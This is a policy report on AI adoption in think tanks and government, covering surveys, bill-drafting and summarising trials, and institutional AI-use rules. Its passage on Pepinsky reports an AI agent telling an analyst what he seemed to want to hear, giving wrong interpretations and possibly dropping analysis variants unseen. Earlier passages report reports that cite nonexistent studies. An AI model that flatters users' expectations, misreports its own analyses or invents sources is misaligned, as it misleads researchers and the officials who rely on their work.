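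The best-known American case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented in May 2025 as a scientific basis for health policy. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (NOTUS, 2025) identified seven cited sources that didn't appear to exist. PolitiFact instead describes the seven as four papers that don't exist and three whose findings the report misdescribed. *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a Washington Post review carried by the Daily Herald, found that at least 37 of the report's 522 footnotes appeared more than once and that some links contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and didn't say whether anyone had used AI.

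Consultants have made the same mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on welfare compliance, after an academic noticed that it cited works that didn't exist.

Outsiders found these cases by checking, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. Invented references are also the easiest errors to find. At a minute each, one person could look up all 522 footnotes in about nine hours. Checking whether the report describes a real paper correctly takes much longer, because someone has to read the paper. Agents that search the web invent fewer sources than the chatbots of 2023 did, so misdescribed papers will probably make up a larger share of the errors.

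An agent can also produce a wrong result from real data. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky tried Claude Code on statistical work and, in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, called it a "game-changer" for cleaning data, running regressions and drawing charts. But in several tests it seemed to guess what he wanted to hear, and gave provocative and wrong interpretations of basic results. His hunch is that the interpretation depends on how the user words the prompt.

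Pepinsky worries more about p-hacking, which means trying many versions of an analysis and reporting one that gives the desired answer. If a policy has no effect and an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. He notes that Claude can produce dozens of variations in minutes, and a user who has handed over the work might not know which ones it dropped. He recommends using agents for tasks that follow rules, but not for argument or interpretation.

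That was in January 2026, and models have improved since, but an analyst can test for the problem. The analyst first writes down which comparison will count, then gives the same data to two fresh sessions, one with a prompt implying that the policy worked and the other with a prompt implying that it failed. If the conclusions differ, the wording of the prompt is affecting the result.

Noticing a bad interpretation takes skill, and some people worry that analysts who depend on AI will lose it. The evidence for this is thin. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others that found reduced cognitive activity in people using AI. But thinking less hard during a task doesn't show that people will be worse at it later, and using a calculator would probably have a similar effect. They also cite research on students that suggests the risk is greatest for those who struggle with writing,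 who were more likely to adopt the AI's text wholesale. Students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking. In a think tank, new research assistants working to a deadline might be similarly at risk.

### Does speed leave more time to think?

Dan Baer, interim president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks AI may lead his think tank to publish less. In *Mission over Model*, Baer (2026) reports early signs that funders will expect faster work. They reason that a report that used to take six months should take much less time with AI. He disagrees, arguing that the reports AI speeds up most are the ones losing their value.

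Baer divides Carnegie's past output into three layers: a little original research, more work that pulls existing research together for policymakers, and even more short explanatory pieces. A primer on peace in the Balkans was a contribution when good overviews were scarce, but a chatbot can now write a decent one on request. He expects the lower two layers to shrink and Carnegie's researchers to spend more time on fieldwork, challenging accepted views and guiding officials through the glut of material.

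He also thinks researchers worry too much about AI's effect on writing and give too little attention to the data work it makes possible. A think tank could now collect the statements of every EU foreign ministry from 1998 to 2024, translate them into English and code them by 200 key terms. That was possible before, but no policy institute could afford it. CSET's work on Chinese military contracts suggests he is right, though CSET had staff to validate the results. Baer says Carnegie would need a lot of training and would have to change how it edits and checks its reports.

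More tentatively, he wonders whether think tanks will keep some research private so that officials have to come to them for it. That might protect an institute's influence, but it would also leave less original work on the open web available to everyone else's models, which could make those models' output even more uniform.

Baer runs an institution that employs experts, so he has an interest in predicting that experts will matter more. He calls his views "emergent intuitions" and offers no data for them. But one of his arguments is a serious challenge to people who want analysts to delegate more to AI. He says that writing a report also makes the researcher an expert, because researchers work out what they think by writing it down.

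People usually justify delegating work to AI by saying it frees them for harder thinking. Wen and colleagues argue that in alignment research, time spent on well-specified problems takes time away from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement. Baer partly agrees, since he wants AI to gather and organise the facts, but they differ over whether the routine work can be separated from the thinking. A scholar with twenty years on NATO can probably separate them. But someone who has never written a history of European security may not know enough to reimagine it, and summarising the history is one way to learn.

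It is also unclear whether people spend the time they save on thinking. They spend some of it checking the AI's work. One British official, writing for the Government Analysis Function, says analysts are moving from producing content towards designing systems and verifying outputs. People also use the time to produce more. Pepinsky could get a draft article from a dataset in ten minutes, and had already seen at least six AI-written papers at one journal. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hao and others in which scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science covered a narrower range of topics.

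If AI cuts the time a think tank researcher needs for a report from six months to three, and the funder then asks for two reports in the same six months, the researcher gains no extra time. A think tank that wants the time for thinking has to agree with its funders to publish the same number of reports as before, or fewer.

Junior staff are the harder case. Clark said on Odd Lots that Anthropic still hires young people, but that some teams now hire slightly fewer of them and more senior people, whose ideas AI multiplies. If policy institutes do the same, fewer people will get the years of practice that made those senior staff useful. Justin Longo, who co-wrote the briefing note study, is trying a different way to train people. In the graduate course he describes in the University of Regina's *Harnessing GenAI*, AI writes the first draft of a briefing note. Comparing his students with others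 who write their own first drafts would directly test Baer's argument.

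## How far have think tanks and governments adopted these tools, and under what rules?

Most policy researchers who answer surveys about AI say they use it, but few use the agents that Clark recommends. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM) received 322 responses from members and non-members to a survey it ran from 29 April to 20 May 2026. According to its *2026 AI Survey Results* (2026), 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for research or policy analysis in the past year, and 65% used AI tools at least weekly. Concern about accuracy was the most common barrier to using AI more, cited by 80%.

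PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that only 29% of respondents to the same survey had used AI coding tools. About 80% had taught themselves to use AI, while 16% had received training from their university or employer. APPAM promoted the survey by email, in its newsletter and on social media, and people who already used AI were probably more likely to answer, so the true figure for the whole profession is likely to be lower than 84%.

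Anthropic surveyed social scientists it had recruited for a study that offered them accounts on Claude Max, a paid version of Claude, and still only a fifth used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. The question covered only command-line tools, so the results leave out use through ordinary desktop apps.

The coding agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same field and career stage. They didn't report submitting more papers to journals, and they may already have been more productive before they had agents. Think tanks publish much of their work without journal review, so an increase in early drafts could reach their readers sooner.

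In Britain, researchers invited 554 policy analysts at 94 think tanks to take a survey, and interviewed eight people in depth. They reported in May 2026 that AI played a small part in policy analysis. Analysts used it for menial tasks and to publicise their work, but still came up with ideas and proposals largely by themselves. The answers may be old, because *Artificial intelligence and think tanks impact on policy analysis*, an earlier paper that seems to come from the same project, gives Bard as an example of the technology, and Google renamed Bard in February 2024.

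An earlier survey, On Think Tanks' *AI use in think tanks* (2024), covered 111 think tank communicators from February to April that year. About 90% used AI at work, but only 22% used it regularly or extensively, and 26% said their organisation's research teams used it. Communications staff do different work from analysts, so the gap between these figures and APPAM's doesn't measure how fast use has grown. None of these surveys reports separate figures for people who study AI policy, who may use the tools more than their colleagues because trying them is part of the job.

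### Legislatures and civil services

Staff in the US House of Representatives already use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. The drafts go to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text. Someone who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch.

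That is one anonymous person's judgement, and nobody has published timings. The office was also busy for other reasons. It prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 58% of its attorneys have less than ten years' service. But the complaint is about work that the advocates' estimates leave out. The ten minutes Schneider reported for getting legal text for his biotech levy covered only his own time. If a congressional office had adopted the text, a lawyer would have had to work out whether the levy applied to revenue or profits.

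As of September 2026, Senate staff could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but weren't authorised to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). Staff who advise senators on how to regulate those tools therefore couldn't try them at work.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which gives members of Congress confidential, nonpartisan analysis, tested whether AI could reduce its backlog of bill summaries. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the resulting summaries met its standards. Legis1 puts the number of AI summaries at 3,000, which would mean fewer than 90 passed.

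CRS judged the summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so the 97% failure rate doesn't mean that 97% of them contained false statements. If a model met each standard 40% of the time, and the four were independent, it would meet all four only about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). A muddled summary would probably fail several standards at once, so the pass rate for each was probably lower than 40%. The result is still poor, though some of the models must have been out of date by the time CRS reported it in June 2026. The expert panel's finding that AI summaries of the FoRGED Act were helpful doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because a summary can help a reader without being good enough to publish under CRS's name.

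CRS now plans to use AI for a smaller part of the work of summarising bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that staff had broken the work into steps. She thought AI could be very helpful with one early step, identifying which bills are going to the floor so that analysts can do those first (*Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). CRS already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyse public comments on regulations. In fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it plans to spend twelve months comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

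In Britain, civil servants had several custom tools by early 2025. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes Redbox, which summarises documents and had more than 1,000 users in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A tool called Consult groups responses to public consultations, and the government says it is a thousand times faster than human analysts. Parlex helps officials plan how to get a bill through Parliament. These three were working tools, but the Department for Business and Trade's app for evidence reviews was a prototype, and the Foreign Office research service ran a pilot.

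The Institute for Government paper also singles out AI policy as a subject on which LLMs are weak, because the field changes faster than their training data is updated. Web search has since reduced this problem, but an official with contacts at AI companies may still know things that nobody has published.

Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025) reports a July–August 2025 survey of 287 UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs. More than half used generative AI in their daily work, and 41.9% had encountered errors caused by it. Only 32% thought their organisation gave enough guidance on using it safely.

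The 41.9% is the share of people who had encountered at least one error, not the share of outputs that were wrong. If 1% of outputs contain an error that the user notices, someone who has read 50 outputs has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of having noticed at least one. The survey result is therefore consistent with a low error rate, but also with a high one if users missed most of the errors.

*The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 senior Australian public servants from 22 agencies, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. They described a mixture of approved tools, trials and private use. Some agencies had assistants that searched their own policies and legislation. Some had both AI and staff summarise submissions to public consultations, then compared the results. Many governments were running trials of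 Microsoft Copilot, mostly for administrative work.

Staff often found the approved tools weaker than the ones they used at home. One official paid for ChatGPT and used it for work on a personal iPad. A ban may therefore just move the work onto devices the agency can't monitor. The interviewees were senior people recruited partly through referrals, so the study shows what kinds of use existed but not how common each was.

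### What two British think tanks allow

Many researchers work without clear rules on AI. In APPAM's survey, 38% said their institution had no formal rules, and 91% agreed that the profession needed clearer standards for disclosing where and how researchers used AI. In the 2024 survey of communicators, a quarter said they had used AI without disclosing it.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, published a detailed policy on AI use in February 2026. RUSI (2026) lets staff use AI for background reading, ideas and outlines, internal memos, social media posts, and shortening or rephrasing brief passages. Staff may not pass off AI-generated research as their own, and they must write any text not marked as AI-generated. They must also tell their managers which tools they use and why, and anyone who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action.

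RUSI also requires a disclaimer on any research output if AI assisted with any part of the research or writing. Its template lists possible uses, such as background research, data analysis, translation and proofreading, and the author fills in the details so that readers can see, for example, that a model analysed a particular dataset.

RUSI's rules on what staff may type into outside tools are much stricter. Staff should enter only short, generic, non-sensitive information that doesn't identify anyone. Read literally, this rule would stop an analyst from pasting in a long public bill, let alone giving an agent 3,000 military contracts. RUSI says it will reconsider the rule if it buys its own software.

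The Institute for Government's AI policy, updated in March 2026, bars staff from using AI to draft press releases or the body text of reports, comments, explainers or podcast scripts. Staff may use AI to suggest a structure before they start writing and to check spelling and grammar afterwards. They may also use it to produce titles, endnotes, web page text, speaker briefings and charts. If the institute makes an exception for body text, it will describe the AI's contribution in that publication. Otherwise, each publication carries a general statement that directs readers to the policy.

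Baer would probably approve of this rule, since he thinks researchers become experts by writing. But the rule allows AI to produce endnotes, and references were the part that failed in South Africa's draft AI policy. Someone still has to check the endnotes, because the institute holds everyone who contributes to its work accountable for accuracy.

### iNNOV8's AI researcher

iNNOV8, a think tank in Sulaymaniyah, Iraq, has gone the other way and openly publishes research written by AI. On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) describes its Dynamic Analysis and Research Assistant, or DARA. Under the guidance of iNNOV8's researchers, DARA proposes papers, outlines them, selects methods and writes drafts. iNNOV8 labels the results as AI-generated and human-supervised, keeps them separate from its staff's own work, and promises to publish the methods and, where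 possible, the prompts.

DARA's first paper proposes three zones for AI use in think tanks. In the first, AI can do mechanical tasks while the researcher stays in charge of the analysis. In the second, AI contributes more of the substance, so the think tank should supervise it more closely and disclose its role. The third covers collecting original data, bringing people together and arguing about what is right, where AI shouldn't replace people. The paper also separates whether to disclose AI use from whether the result is good enough to publish. Disclosing AI use doesn't make a paper accurate, so DARA will be more useful as an experiment if iNNOV8 also publishes the errors its staff find.

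### Do the rules meet the CRAFT principles?

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, offers a standard for comparing these policies. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The principles are for policymakers, but most apply equally well to think tanks.

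An institution controls its use of AI when it decides what to use a model for, chooses the model and infrastructure deliberately, and can still do the work without it. The Institute for Government's ban on AI drafting helps staff stay able to work without a model, because they keep writing. RUSI leaves the choice of tool largely to individuals. Neither policy protects the tasks through which junior staff learn, although the Institute for Government has recommended that the civil service reserve some basic research for junior officials so that they learn enough to judge a model's work.

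The principle of rigour requires people to check a model's output against the original sources and their own expertise. RUSI says staff must always check facts before relying on an output. The Institute for Government makes staff responsible for accuracy but doesn't set out a checking procedure. Neither asks for an error rate when a model sorts thousands of documents.

The accountability principle requires a named person to answer for each decision the model contributed to. Both institutes hold their staff responsible, but RUSI's template disclaimer ends by declining responsibility or liability for how the content is used or interpreted. Although such wording is common in legal notices, placing it beside a list of AI uses could suggest that RUSI doesn't fully stand behind the work. For DARA, "human-supervised" satisfies the principle only if readers can find out who did the supervising.

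Fairness gets the least attention. It requires people to ask which groups and ideas the model has left out, then look for them elsewhere. RUSI warns staff about bias, but the Institute for Government's policy doesn't mention it. The research tool in the Foreign Office pilot was biased towards the Global North. A review of AI regulation with the same bias could cover the EU and the US at length and barely mention Kenya.

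To be transparent, publications should disclose more about their use of AI when it shapes the substance than when it only improves the wording. RUSI's disclaimer comes close to this standard. The Institute for Government's policy is strict about wording, but it doesn't require a publication to disclose that AI analysed the data behind it, which matters more to a reader deciding whether to trust the findings.

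The CRAFT paper also argues that undisclosed AI use isn't plagiarism, because no other person's work has been taken, whereas RUSI treats it under its plagiarism policy. A researcher working under a plagiarism policy might think that rewriting every sentence solves the problem, but readers would still need to know that a model chose the evidence.

CRAFT discloses that an LLM helped gather and synthesise sources, criticise the document, draft its summary table and edit the text. It doesn't name the model, and RUSI's template doesn't include the model's name either. Because results go out of date quickly, authors should add the model's name and the month they used it.

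### Confidentiality and dependence on vendors

A company may store what a researcher types into its chatbot or use it to train later models. RUSI tells staff to opt out of data collection, delete their prompts and keep confidential material out of the tools. CRS promises members of Congress to keep their questions confidential, so its analysts can't put those questions into a free chatbot. Legis1 says only the more expensive versions would let CRS create a closed system. In Australia, interviewees told Hart and colleagues that some models process data overseas, which breaks government rules, and that small agencies have little bargaining power with vendors.

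AI policy researchers have a further problem, because they may be studying the vendor whose model they use. If an analyst gives Claude a draft report criticising Anthropic to edit, along with notes from an interview with one of the company's employees, the text reaches Anthropic's servers even if the analyst has opted out of training. The analyst could use a competitor's model, but the competitor might also want to know what is in the report. Neither RUSI's policy nor the Institute for Government's covers this case.

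CRS will face a version of this problem, because the companies behind the five tools it plans to test all have an interest in the AI bills it summarises. The Library of Congress, which includes CRS, has asked for $5.4 million to build its own platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The platform would give the Library more control over its data, but if it were built on a commercial model, it would still depend on the company that made the model.

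Vendors can also raise prices, change their terms or have an outage. Australian officials noted that agencies have to keep paying staff who can do the work by hand in case a tool fails. Governments can cut off access too. When the US government made Anthropic block foreign users from its two leading models in 2026, a London think tank studying that policy could have lost its main research tool.

For confidential work, an institute can reduce these risks by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. It would need suitable hardware and someone to maintain the system. For other work, it can save its prompts and instructions in a form that another company's model can use. If it accepts free or discounted access from a company it studies, it should declare that alongside its other funding.
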